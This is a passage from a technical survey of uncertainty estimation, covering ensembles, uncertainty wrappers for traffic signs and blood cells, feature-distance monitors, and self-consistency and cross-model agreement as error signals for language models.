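In their July 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg rate deep ensembles as the gold standard for the quality of uncertainty estimates. They attribute this quality to the variety produced by training complete networks separately. They rate some methods that need only a single run as equal to ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs. These methods measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images.

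Direct comparisons from 2026 mostly support that assessment. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compared a single network, dropout, a deep ensemble and BatchEnsemble, a variant that needs fewer resources because its members share most of their weights. All used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The deep ensemble had the best accuracy and calibration on both clean and corrupted images, and was best at distinguishing pictures of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. At the highest level of corruption, though, its accuracy was only 57.5% and its ECE was 0.206.

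Results on tabular data are less favourable. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026), the methods often tied on ordinary data but differed more under distribution shift. Under shift on Adult, a set of census records, BatchEnsemble gave better uncertainty estimates than the deep ensemble, which beat dropout.

*Courtroom Analogy* (2026) compared an ensemble of five networks with MoDEX, a single network that combines several internal experts in one run. The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve, another measure of ranking, where 100 is perfect.

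| Task, after training on CIFAR-10 | Ensemble of five | MoDEX |
|---|---|---|
| Separating right answers from wrong ones | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| Detecting house numbers | 84.8 | 91.6 |
| Detecting CIFAR-100 images | 89.2 | 89.3 |

The two were also almost equally accurate (92.6% and 92.5%). On this evidence, the four additional networks helped very little. But the comparison comes from the paper that introduced MoDEX and covers one small set of images.

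### When an ensemble is worth its cost

If a system only needs to accept or reject answers under conditions similar to those in its training data, the MSP of one network is the sensible starting point. Using an ensemble instead is justified only if it makes fewer confident errors on labelled cases at the same coverage.

An ensemble can be worth using just because it makes fewer errors. On ImageNet, an ensemble of five networks made about 31 fewer errors per 1,000 images than a single network, which leaves fewer errors to detect. That may justify the extra computation for a hospital that analyses a few hundred scans a day, but not for a small device that has to process 30 images a second.

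The case for an ensemble is stronger when someone reads the confidence as a probability and conditions are likely to change. An ensemble usually loses calibration more slowly than a single network with a fixed temperature. In the ImageNet results, the upper quartile of the ECE was 0.053 for the ensemble and 0.129 for the single network. The ensemble will still become overconfident if conditions change enough.

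Dropout is worth trying on a network that already uses it, since it requires only more runs. Anyone considering an ensemble should also try a larger single network and one of the newer single-run methods. If an ensemble of five beats only the original network, the gain may come from the extra computation and not from having five separate predictions.

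## Estimating the error rate from outside the network

The members of an ensemble learn from the same data, so they can agree on a wrong answer. Rain, darkness and dirt on the lens make such mistakes more likely, and a car can detect these conditions without relying on the network's answer. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) proposed a separate model, the uncertainty wrapper, which takes the conditions of use as input and returns an upper limit on the network's error rate under those conditions, based on labelled cases.

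Bandyszak, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2021), in *Handling Uncertainty in Collaborative Embedded Systems Engineering*, give several reasons for separating the estimate from the network. A wrapper can use information that doesn't help the network read a sign, such as the car's GPS position. It treats the network as a black box, so it works even if a supplier reveals only the network's answers. Safety engineers can inspect its rules, which is hardly possible with a network's weights. Bandyszak and colleagues also call a wrapper's estimates unbiased because they don't rely on the network's training data, but temperature scaling uses held-out cases too. The wrapper's use of extra information is the stronger argument. A single temperature can't correct a network that is overconfident only in rain, but a separate error rate for rain can.

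### Three sources of uncertainty

Bandyszak and colleagues use a classification that Kläs and Vollmer proposed in 2018. It divides the causes of error into three groups, each of which calls for a different kind of measurement:

- Model fit covers the errors a network makes even in good conditions, for instance because it had too few training examples. Ordinary testing measures how common they are.
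- Input quality covers the additional errors that come from poor conditions, such as rain, backlight or a dirty lens. Estimating these requires data on how the error rate changes with the conditions.
- Scope compliance concerns use outside the setting for which developers trained and tested the network. Tests on German roads give no error rate for New York, so the system has to check that it is still in Germany.

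Kläs and Jöckel, in *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, illustrate the difference this makes with a network that detects a "limit 50" sign in three situations. The wrapper calculates its limits at a requested confidence level, for example 99.99%:

| Place and weather | Wrapper's upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| Germany, dry | 0.2% |
| Germany, 7 mm of rain per hour | 1.7% |
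| New York, dry | 100% |

The figures are an illustration, not test results. The 100% for New York means that no labelled case supports a limit below 100%, not that the answer is wrong.

### Building a wrapper

Building a wrapper takes six steps:

1. Choose conditions that probably affect the error rate and that the system can observe while running. A rain sensor can measure some of them directly, while others need a detector of their own, such as a second network trained to recognize rain in the image.
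2. Run the network on labelled cases, and record the conditions and whether each answer was right.
3. Fit a decision tree to these records. The tree sorts cases into groups through a series of simple tests, such as whether more than 2 mm of rain is falling per hour.
4. Sort a fresh set of labelled cases with the finished tree and count the errors in each group. Merge groups that contain too few cases.
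5. Replace each group's observed error rate with an upper limit.
6. Add a check that the system is within its intended scope.

When the system runs, the wrapper only has to find the group that matches the current conditions and return its limit.

In step 3, a program picks the test that makes the resulting groups as uniform as possible. Groß and colleagues used the Gini index, which for a group with error rate p is 2p(1 − p). This is the chance that the network is right on one of two randomly drawn cases and wrong on the other. Gerber and colleagues show an example tree for a network that detects pedestrians and is wrong in 28% of cases. The first test splits the cases into groups with error rates of 13% and 46%, which lowers the average Gini index from 0.40 to about 0.35. Further tests produce groups with error rates from 5% to 93%.

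Step 4 needs fresh cases because the program chose the tests that looked best on the first set, and they looked best partly by luck. The two sets can also have different mixes of conditions. Groß and colleagues built their tree on images with every defect at low, medium and high intensity, so that even rare defects appeared often enough. They estimated the error rates on images with a realistic mix of defects.

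Suppose one group consists of images taken in daylight, without rain and through a clean lens. It contains 1,000 of the fresh cases, and the network got 8 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 0.8%, and the binomial upper limit at 95% confidence is about 1.4%.

A tree with 50 groups has 50 such limits, and at 95% confidence, two or three of them could be too low by chance. Designers therefore often choose a higher confidence level. At 99.9%, the chance that at least one of the 50 limits is too low is at most 5%, but the limit for the example group rises to about 2.1%.

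Smaller groups also have higher limits. If the tree divided the same 1,000 cases into eight groups of 125, each with one error, every group's observed error rate would still be 0.8%, but its limit at 95% confidence would be 3.7%. More tests are worthwhile only if they separate groups whose true error rates differ.

The scope check can be a fixed boundary, such as a map of Germany, or a measure of how similar the current data are to those used in development. Let s be the probability that the system is outside its scope and q the upper limit for the group. A cautious designer assumes that every answer outside the scope is wrong, which gives

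u ≤ s + (1 − s) · q

When a car is near the border and its GPS signal is imprecise, there might be a 5% chance that it has already left Germany. If q is 1.4%, the combined limit is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.014, or 6.3%.

### How the guarantee differs from a conformal one

A wrapper and split-conformal calibration both work with any network and need labelled cases that resemble future ones. The wrapper keeps the network's single answer and guarantees an upper limit on how often such answers are wrong, while split-conformal calibration returns a set of answers and controls how often the set contains the right one. The set may be more useful in a car that can safely obey the lower of two speed limits, but a doctor deciding whether to accept a diagnosis needs to know how often such diagnoses are wrong.

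The guarantees also cover different populations, since a conformal rate of 90% is an average over all conditions, whereas a wrapper gives a limit on the error rate for each group. A wet autumn can raise a network's overall error rate, but if the wrapper has separate groups for dry weather and rain, their limits remain valid however often it rains. They fail if the rain gets heavier than it was in the labelled cases.

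*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compares the two methods with each other and with an estimate from inside the network. The wrapper gave the most reliable error estimates for single answers, which conformal prediction was not designed to provide. For sets, a combination of the two methods did best. It adapted the sets better to the difficulty of each case and came closer to the promised rate within subgroups.

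### Tests on pedestrians and traffic signs

In a 2021 benchmark, Jöckel and Kläs compared wrappers with deep ensembles under unfavourable conditions, such as a shortage of training data. According to Gerber and colleagues, the results showed that wrappers were especially useful in those conditions. That is plausible, because a network with too little training can be overconfident, while a wrapper measures the network's actual errors on other cases.

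Gerber and colleagues tested wrappers on pedestrian detection in a driving simulator. They drew the weather from ten years of German records and used about 400,000 labelled cases to set the limits and another 400,000 to test them. Knowing the conditions helped predict individual errors. The decision tree had a Brier score of 0.122, which is 40% lower than the 0.203 that a constant estimate of 28% would have scored.

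A real car would probably gain less, because the simulator recorded the exact distance to every pedestrian, including those the network missed. If a car's camera system misses a pedestrian, the car needs another sensor to measure that distance.

The conditions were much less useful for predicting errors on traffic signs. Groß and colleagues used series of ten images taken as a car approaches a sign. For single images, the basic wrapper had a Brier score of 0.066, while a constant estimate equal to the network's error rate of 7.9% would have had a score of 0.073. Rain, darkness and dirt on the lens thus affected the error rate but didn't help much to predict which images the network would get wrong.

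Combining the answers for successive images by majority vote lowered the error rate to 5.6% on average and to 3.7% by the tenth image. Estimating the uncertainty of the combined answer is harder. If three images each have an error rate of 10%, multiplying the rates gives 0.1%, but this is correct only if the errors are independent, and dirt on the sign can spoil all three images.

Groß and colleagues therefore added information about the series to the decision tree:

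- the share of answers so far that agree with the current majority
- the number of images so far
- the number of different answers so far
- the total certainty of the agreeing answers, where an answer's certainty is 1 minus the basic wrapper's limit.

They compared this tree with simpler ways to estimate the uncertainty of the combined answer. Overconfidence here is the part of the Brier score that comes from uncertainty estimates below the observed error rate.

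| Estimate for the combined answer | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for the latest image | 0.0498 | 0.00004 |
| Product of the limits for all images so far | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Lowest limit so far | 0.0481 | 0.0002 |
| Highest limit so far | 0.0588 | below 0.000001 |
| Tree with information about the series | 0.0356 | 0 |

The product has a slightly better Brier score than the limit for the latest image, but its overconfidence is more than 100 times as high, which makes it the worst choice in the table for a safety monitor. The tree with series information did best on both measures. For 65.9% of the cases, it gave an upper limit of 0.72% on the error rate, at a confidence level of 99.9%.

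Most of the improvement came from the network's own answers over time. A constant estimate would have scored 0.0526, hardly worse than the limit for the latest image, which reflects only the conditions. The share of agreeing answers and their total certainty were enough to reach the best score without the other two items. This version of the wrapper is therefore less independent of the network than the basic one. Groß and colleagues did not compare this version with the network's MSP, so it is unclear which ranks errors better.

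The confidence level of 99.9% also assumes that the labelled cases are independent, and here they were not. The images that set the limits came from 392 filmed approaches to signs, and Groß and colleagues reused each approach under 28 simulated settings. As an extreme example, suppose a group has 1,000 images without an error, but they show only 100 signs, and the network is either right on all ten images of a sign or wrong on all ten. The upper limit at 95% confidence is then 3%, instead of the 0.3% that 1,000 independent images would give. The limits were not too low on the test signs, but those tests don't establish 99.9% confidence.

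### A test on blood cells

*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to flow cytometry, in which a machine sends blood cells past a laser one at a time and measures the light they give off. Small neural networks identified four types of immune cell from these measurements. The blood came from 100 healthy donors, and each sample had about 65,000 measured events, nearly all of them cells.

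Rain and darkness don't affect this task, so Jöckel and colleagues gave the wrapper other inputs: the light measurements, the network's answer, how many other cells in the sample had similar measurements, and how often the network gave those cells the same answer. The networks were wrong on fewer than 1% of cells. For natural killer cells, the hardest type, a constant estimate would have had a Brier score of 0.0066. The simplest wrapper scored 0.0051 and the best one 0.0043.

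Doctors mainly need to know the share of each cell type in a sample, and adding up the error limits for single cells gives a range for it. Suppose the network labels 1,000 cells as lymphocytes, each with an upper error limit of 2%, and 500 cells as something else, each with a limit of 4%. Up to 20 of the 1,000 may be wrong, and up to 20 of the 500 may be lymphocytes, so the range is 980 to 1,020 lymphocytes.

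Samples with wide ranges were worth checking, though the network had not always made a mistake. In one sample, the network was right and the human labelling was less accurate. In another, two cell types overlapped so much that a person could not have separated them either, and the remedy was a new blood sample or different chemical markers.

In a third sample, the network was wrong and the range was too narrow to include the true share. Jöckel and colleagues suspect the same problem as with the traffic signs. They had set the limits with 2.3 million events, but these came from only 33 blood samples, and events from one sample are not independent. Collecting enough independent events would take an unrealistic number of samples.

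### Hard boundaries and hidden conditions

A decision tree changes its estimate abruptly at each boundary. If one test is whether a pedestrian is more than 15 metres away, the error limit can jump when the distance grows from 14.9 to 15.1 metres, even though the image hardly changes. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives. Only the random forest, which averages many trees, had a better Brier score than the single tree (0.119 against 0.122). The other four scored between 0.136 and 0.163.

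All five alternatives also appeared far more overconfident than the single tree. This comparison is probably unfair, because measuring overconfidence requires grouping cases with the same estimate. A smooth method gives nearly every case its own estimate, and such tiny groups make even a good estimate look wrong. Still, a single tree has the practical advantage that designers can count the errors in each group and calculate a limit.

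Conditions that nobody measures are a more serious problem. Suppose the group with 8 errors in 1,000 cases consists of 950 clear signs with 2 errors and 50 faded signs with 6. The car has no sensor for faded paint, so every sign in the group gets the limit of 1.4%, although the network is wrong on 12% of the faded ones. The limit is correct for this mix of signs, but on a road where a fifth of the signs are faded, the group's error rate would be about 2.6%, well above the limit.

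The conditions that cause the most errors may also be the hardest to cover with labelled cases, because they may be rare in a representative sample and difficult to collect (Kläs, 2018, *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*). Simulated rain and dirt can supply the missing cases, but the reliability of the limits then depends on how accurate the simulation is.

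The studies of traffic signs and blood cells both left out the scope check because all their data came from within the intended scope, so they don't show how well a wrapper detects inputs from outside that scope. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) doesn't test this either. It tests a different kind of monitor and assumes that a separate one detects when the car leaves its intended conditions.

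### Recent methods and standards

Engineers have to decide which conditions to measure, and leaving one out can make a limit far too low. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, derive the list of conditions from a hazard analysis, which works backwards from possible accidents to their causes. They then combine these conditions with uncertainties from the data and the neural network in a Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain factors affect one another. Their case study is object detection for self-parking cars. The analysis makes the choice of conditions more systematic, but it can still miss a cause nobody thought of.

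An upper limit on the error rate doesn't determine which actions are safe. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) presents a method for determining this in systems whose movements are predictable but whose perception is not. The method uses labelled data to calculate a range for the probability of each perception error. A program then tracks every situation the system might be in, given what it has perceived so far, and blocks any action that could be too dangerous. If the true error probabilities lie within the ranges, every permitted action meets a stated minimum level of safety for a limited number of steps. In four case studies, the method made the system safer than existing methods did. As with a wrapper, the guarantee depends on labelled data that match the conditions of use.

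In 2023, *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* reported that the industry had not agreed which methods are enough to evaluate a learned component in a safety-critical system. It also distinguished the width of a confidence interval from the completeness of the evidence behind it. The upper limit of 1.4% accounts for chance variation among the 1,000 cases, but not for the possibility that they were the wrong cases to collect.

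DIN (2024), the German standards body, has since published DIN SPEC 92005, a free 46-page specification on uncertainty quantification in machine learning. Fraunhofer IESE, where Kläs and Jöckel work, says it contains common terms, an overview of methods, requirements, and examples of how to meet them with methods such as wrappers. The institute helped to write the specification, and Kläs was deputy chairman, so the use of wrappers as an example is not an independent endorsement. The wrapper evaluations described here also come from that institute.

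### Distance from the training data

A monitor can also measure how far a new image is from the training images. Comparing pixels works poorly because two photographs of the same sign can differ in almost every pixel, so most methods instead compare the features that the network computes from each image.

The Mahalanobis distance compares an image with the average of a class and takes into account how the features normally vary. For an image with features z,

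D = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

where μ is the average feature list of the class, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together.

Suppose there are two features, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. For feature values a and b, the formula then becomes

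D² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19

An image with the values 1 and 1 has a distance of 1.0, while one with the values 1 and −1 has a distance of 4.5. Both are the same straight-line distance from the average, and each value is ordinary on its own, but the second combination hardly ever occurs in this class.

Nearest-neighbour methods find the individual training images whose features are closest to those of the new image, without computing an average. A monitor can reject the new image if these neighbours are too far away, or it can look at their labels. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) finds the neighbours in every layer of the network and counts those whose label differs from the predicted class. It then compares this count with the counts for held-out labelled images.

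For example, a monitor might look up five neighbours in each of four layers and find that 12 of the 20 have a different label from the predicted one. If only 3 of 100 held-out images had a count that high, the prediction has a credibility of 3%. Papernot and McDaniel tested this on distorted images and images from unfamiliar classes, and found that credibility was below 10% while the network's own confidence was between 20% and 50%.

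The neighbours can also show why a prediction is doubtful. A network may give two classes equal probability because it was not trained on similar images or because the image is ambiguous. The image is unfamiliar if the nearest training images are far away, and ambiguous if they are close but have mixed labels.

These distances are only partly independent of the network, because the training images and their labels are outside evidence but the network computes the features. If it learned features that leave out a detail distinguishing two signs, the signs will have nearly the same features and distances. This feature overlap accounted for most of the unfamiliar images missed in the colour-photograph tests by Pearce and colleagues.

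A network can misclassify an image that is close to its training data. If dirt makes a "limit 30" sign look like a "limit 80" sign, its features may lie in the middle of the "limit 80" class, where the distance to the training data is small and all the neighbours have the label "limit 80". Conversely, a familiar sign on an unusual background can be far from the training data and still be easy to classify.

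For this reason, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026), in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, treat rejecting errors and rejecting unfamiliar inputs as separate tasks. Their monitor, SPROUT, computes several uncertainty measures and learns from them when to reject an answer. They tested it on 35 datasets with more than 20 classifiers. SPROUT consistently rejected a significant share of the wrong answers, and in some cases all of them. As with any monitor, its usefulness also depends on how many right answers it rejects.

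A distance of 4.5 might correspond to a 2% error rate for one network and 40% for another, so the distance alone doesn't give an error rate. A designer can use labelled cases to relate the two by adding the distance to the conditions in a wrapper's decision tree, which then gives near and far images separate error limits. The blood-cell study added a similar measure, the density of similar cells, to the tree, and this lowered the Brier score for lymphocytes from 0.0029 to 0.0026.

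## Repeated sampling and cross-checking for language models

An uncertainty wrapper works because conditions such as rain recur and measurably affect the error rate. Questions to a language model rarely come with such conditions, but a user can ask the same model many times, or ask other models, and check how well the answers agree. Comparing the answers helps detect errors that vary between them. Asking one model repeatedly doesn't reveal the errors it makes every time, and other models may not reveal them either, because different models share some of those errors.

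### Agreement among repeated samples

A language model samples its tokens at random, so it may give different answers to the same question. Self-consistency is the share of samples that give the most common answer. If we ask a model for the capital of Australia ten times and it answers Canberra seven times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once, the self-consistency is 0.7.

Counting answers is easy when they are numbers or option letters. With free text, "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are different strings with the same meaning, so semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a version in which a separate small model judges whether one answer implies another, and two answers belong to the same group only if each implies the other. "Canberra" implies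 "a city in Australia", but not the reverse, so these two would be in separate groups.

If group k contains a share pₖ of the samples, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

For the groups of seven, two and one, this gives

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits. Ten different answers would give the maximum entropy of 2.30 nats. Entropy also depends on how the minority answers split. If the three answers other than Canberra had been three different cities, the self-consistency would still be 0.7, but the entropy would rise to 0.94 nats.

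Now suppose all ten samples answer Sydney. There is one group with a share of 1, so the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. Ten correct answers would also give zero. Both measures describe only how concentrated the answers are, not which answer is right.

Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature, which divides the logits just as in temperature scaling. If the logits of two one-word answers differ by 2, the model picks the leading one 88% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 98% of the time at 0.5. A threshold on agreement is therefore valid only at the temperature used to set it. A small number of samples also gives only a rough estimate of agreement. In ten samples, an answer that the model gives 70% of the time will often appear anywhere from five to nine times.

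When the answer is a single token, repeated sampling only estimates the token probability, which the model has already computed. Sampling can provide more information when the model writes out its reasoning first, because each sample may reach its answer through different steps.

### Rephrasing the question

Repeating a prompt word for word does not show whether the answer depends on the wording. SPUQ, a method from 2024, rephrases the question several times and compares the new answers with the original one. Rephrasings that stay closer to the original question count for more. If x₀ and y₀ are the original question and answer, xᵢ and yᵢ are the i-th rephrasing and its answer, and s is a similarity score, the confidence in the original answer is

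C = Σᵢ s(x₀, xᵢ) · s(y₀, yᵢ) / Σᵢ s(x₀, xᵢ)

Suppose three rephrasings have similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 to the original question. The first two produce the same answer as the original (similarity 1), and the third produces an unrelated one (similarity 0). Weighting each answer's similarity by its question's similarity gives a confidence of 1.8/2.4, or 0.75. Without the weights, it would be 0.67.

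A rephrased question, like an altered image, must keep the same right answer. In Germany, "Who leads the country?" and "Who is the head of state?" have different answers, though the questions may seem equivalent. A model would be correct to change its answer between them, but the method would wrongly count the change as uncertainty.

### High agreement on wrong answers

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from three sizes of GPT-4.1. Each participant asked two of the models a set of questions, or asked one model using two kinds of prompt, and drew 50 samples per question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, and from AIME, a mathematics competition.

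On the science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of the results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those (95% interval 40% to 56%). Its error rate over all the results was 52%, so requiring 80% agreement hardly reduced it. Agreement was more useful for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, whose error rate on the same questions was 48% overall and 36% among the high-agreement results. On another selection of questions, asking GPT-4.1-mini to reason step by step lowered its error rate among high-agreement results from 39% to 28%.

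These figures have several limits:

- The 48% is a share of results, not of different questions, and several participants often tested the same question.
- The participants wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded the exact model versions.
- Some questions seem ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, which exaggerates the error rate.
- The models date from 2025, and none had training for long reasoning.

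Ding repeated part of the comparison with a fixed prompt and recorded model versions, using 48 questions and 20 samples for each. Both models got 48% right, but GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other more (0.89 on average, against 0.82 for the other model). This makes it less likely that differing prompts or versions caused the extra agreement. A smaller test on Claude models, with ten samples per question, had a similar result. On 88% of the questions, at least 80% of Claude Opus 4.7's samples gave the same answer, and 36% of those majority answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of the high-agreement answers were wrong.

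Some of the agreement depended on an option's position rather than its content. When Ding put the options in two other random orders, GPT-4.1 chose the same content every time on only 56% of 48 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on 35%. Both models also tended to avoid option D, whatever it contained. Reordering the options is therefore an easy additional test for multiple-choice questions.

### Errors that every sample repeats

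Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the extreme case. They took each model's most likely answer and drew 15 more samples. If all 16 answers had the same meaning and were wrong, they called it a self-consistent error. They then measured how well several scores separated right answers from these errors, and from errors that varied between samples. The table averages their AUROCs over four models and two sets of factual questions:

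| Score | Errors that vary | Errors that every sample repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe of the model's activations | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probes of two models' activations | 0.94 | 0.86 |

On errors that vary, semantic entropy was the best of the three scores that need no training. On repeated errors, its performance fell below 0.5 in six of the eight combinations of model and question set. The definition makes a poor result almost inevitable, because if all the samples for an error agree, its entropy is zero and no right answer can score lower. The drop in the other scores is more informative, because the definition doesn't require it.

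A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled answers to predict errors from a network's activations. Tan and colleagues improved theirs by giving the question and answer to another language model and training a probe on that model's activations too. This helped in every combination. For Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, it worked best with a larger model from a different family, which raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.879. The larger model's probe alone reached 0.874, so a user could apply the method to answers from a closed model, given an open model to process them and enough labelled answers.

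Larger models do not seem to make fewer self-consistent errors. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the number of these errors stayed about the same or rose slightly with model size, while errors that varied between samples became much rarer. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the bigger models' mistakes.

### Why more samples do not help

A model's samples can agree on a wrong answer just because the model gives that answer a high probability. If it answers "Sydney" with a probability of 0.8, about 80% of independent samples will be "Sydney". In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the agreement on wrong answers this explains. They estimated a model's answer probabilities for each question from some of its runs, simulated independent samples with those probabilities,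 and compared the result with a held-out run.

For five open models, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement. In Ding's data on GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on the science questions and 59% to 78% on the mathematics questions. The rest could be due to preferences that varied between runs, which is plausible because the participants wrote different prompts. Drawing more samples measures a model's preference more precisely, but it provides no evidence that the preferred answer is right.

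Majority voting can make a model worse on some questions. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 30% and one wrong answer has 45%. A single sample is right 30% of the time, but the majority vote of 64 samples is right less than 10% of the time. If the two probabilities are swapped, voting raises the success rate from 45% to over 90%.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often each case occurs on the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond:

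| Model | Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | Average accuracy, one sample | Average accuracy, vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 34.2% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.7% | 27.3% | 31.3% |

The average rose because gains on a minority of questions outweighed losses on the rest. Agreement among the sampled answers did not show which questions would benefit from voting. On the questions with the highest agreement, Llama's majority answer was right only 28.6% of the time, barely better than guessing among four options. These results come from two small models that do poorly on this test, and voting probably does less harm on questions a model usually gets right.

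### How reasoning changes the errors

As with the redrawn charts, a vote is more likely to pick a wrong answer when the errors coincide. Suppose three of eight samples are right. If the five wrong answers all differ, the right answer wins with three votes to one for each of the others. If four of the wrong answers are the same, that answer wins by four votes to three.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures this with a collision index. For a problem with n wrong samples, of which nₐ give the wrong answer a,

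C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

This is the chance that two wrong samples, picked at random, have the same answer. If five wrong samples all have different answers, it is 0. If four have the same answer and one has a different answer, it is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0)/(5 × 4), or 0.6.

Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one would not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two usually differ in size and training as well. Althoubi avoided this by using two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a chain of reasoning, using the same weights. Each answered every problem eight times in each mode. These are the average collision indexes for the larger model, Qwen3-32B:

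| Benchmark | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, four options) | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions, ten options) | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The index also rose on all five benchmarks for Qwen3-8B, by 0.035 to 0.147, so it rose in all ten comparisons. Part of this could have been a selection effect, because a reasoning model makes fewer errors and those that remain may come from harder problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough such problems.

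With reasoning on, the remaining errors were harder to outvote, but there were fewer of them. The right answer wins the vote whenever more than half the samples are right, so the way the wrong answers split matters only on the other problems. On average, fewer than half the samples were right on 36.9% of problems with reasoning off and 13.6% with reasoning on.

These effects roughly cancelled out on MATH-500. Althoubi compared four reasoning models with four non-reasoning models, counting each Qwen3 mode as a separate model. In both groups, voting over eight samples instead of using one removed about a quarter of the errors.

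Agreement remained a good way to rank answers on MATH-500. For Qwen3-8B, its AUROC was 0.952 with reasoning off and 0.918 with reasoning on. On the other four benchmarks together, turning reasoning on lowered it from 0.869 to 0.805. Weighting the votes by other confidence signals was not significantly better than a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark. These experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show how large the effects are in frontier models.

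### Disagreement between models

If one model always answers "Sydney" and four others answer "Canberra", comparing the models reveals a problem that repeatedly sampling the first one would miss. Deep ensembles of classifiers use the same idea, but training several large language models to do this would be extremely expensive. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) instead uses models that different companies have already trained.

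Their method needs only the text of the answers. Let S_self be the average similarity between two answers from the model under test, and S_cross the average similarity between one of its answers and one from another model. Then

- uncertainty within the model = 1 − S_self
- uncertainty between models = S_self − S_cross
- total uncertainty = 1 − S_cross

Suppose a model's answers to one question have a self-similarity of 0.95 and a cross-model similarity of 0.40. The uncertainty is 0.05 within the model and 0.55 between models, for a total of 0.60. On another question, the same model has a self-similarity of 0.60 and a cross-model similarity of 0.55, so the uncertainty is 0.40 within the model and 0.05 between models, for a total of 0.45. The first answer looks much safer if judged by self-consistency alone, but its total uncertainty is higher.

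S_self cancels out when the two parts are added, so the total depends only on how similar the model's answers are to those of other models. The separate parts are still useful for diagnosis, because one would expect a confident error to produce a low value within the model and a high value between models.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, including trivia, translation and summarization, with 100 prompts per task. To keep the cost equal, they compared ten samples from one model with two samples from each of the five. Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC than uncertainty within the model on every task:

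- The gain was largest on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts (0.15), on questions about a conversation (0.14) and on translation from German (0.13).
- With all the tasks pooled, the AUROC rose from 0.707 to 0.746.
- On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

If each model answered only the 80% of HotpotQA questions with the lowest uncertainty, its accuracy would average 69.2% when the total is used to measure uncertainty and 66.2% when self-consistency is used. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the total did worse (73.0% against 75.0%).

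The method works less well when a question has many good answers. Two accurate summaries of an article may have little in common, so disagreement between them doesn't mean that either is wrong. The method can also overstate the uncertainty of a model that is more accurate than the others. Llama-3.1-8B was the most accurate of the five models on school mathematics problems, and the others often disagreed with it because they were wrong. Its AUROC on those problems fell from 0.727 to 0.626 when total uncertainty replaced uncertainty within the model.

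The similarity score is another weak point. Hamidieh and colleagues convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compare the lists. Wang and Zhang point out that two sentences can be close by this measure and still contradict each other on a date or a name. For example, "The war ended in 1648" and "The war ended in 1658" would probably score as very similar.

### Errors that models share

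Agreement between models is strong evidence for an answer only if the models rarely make the same mistake. Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, both would be right on 49% of questions, and both would choose the same wrong option on 3%. When they agreed, their answer would be right 94% of the time.

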